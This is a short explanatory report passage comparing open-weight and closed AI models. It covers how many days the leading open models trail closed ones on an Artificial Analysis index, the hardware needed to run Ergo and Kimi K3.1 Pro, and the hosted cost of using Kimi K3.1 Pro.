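The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of ability from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap could be wider, because closed developers may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models.

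Neither model fits on an ordinary desktop. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 gigabytes at 4-bit precision, more than four DGX Sparks can hold. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is as large as Kimi K3, its weights would fill 13 DGX Sparks, which would cost about $61,000, or $1,700 a month over three years. A model that fits on one machine will usually be further behind the closed models than Raschka's figures suggest.

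A customer can use the leading open model without owning the hardware to run it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives its hosted price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate, the agent user's 100 calls a day would cost about $100 a month.
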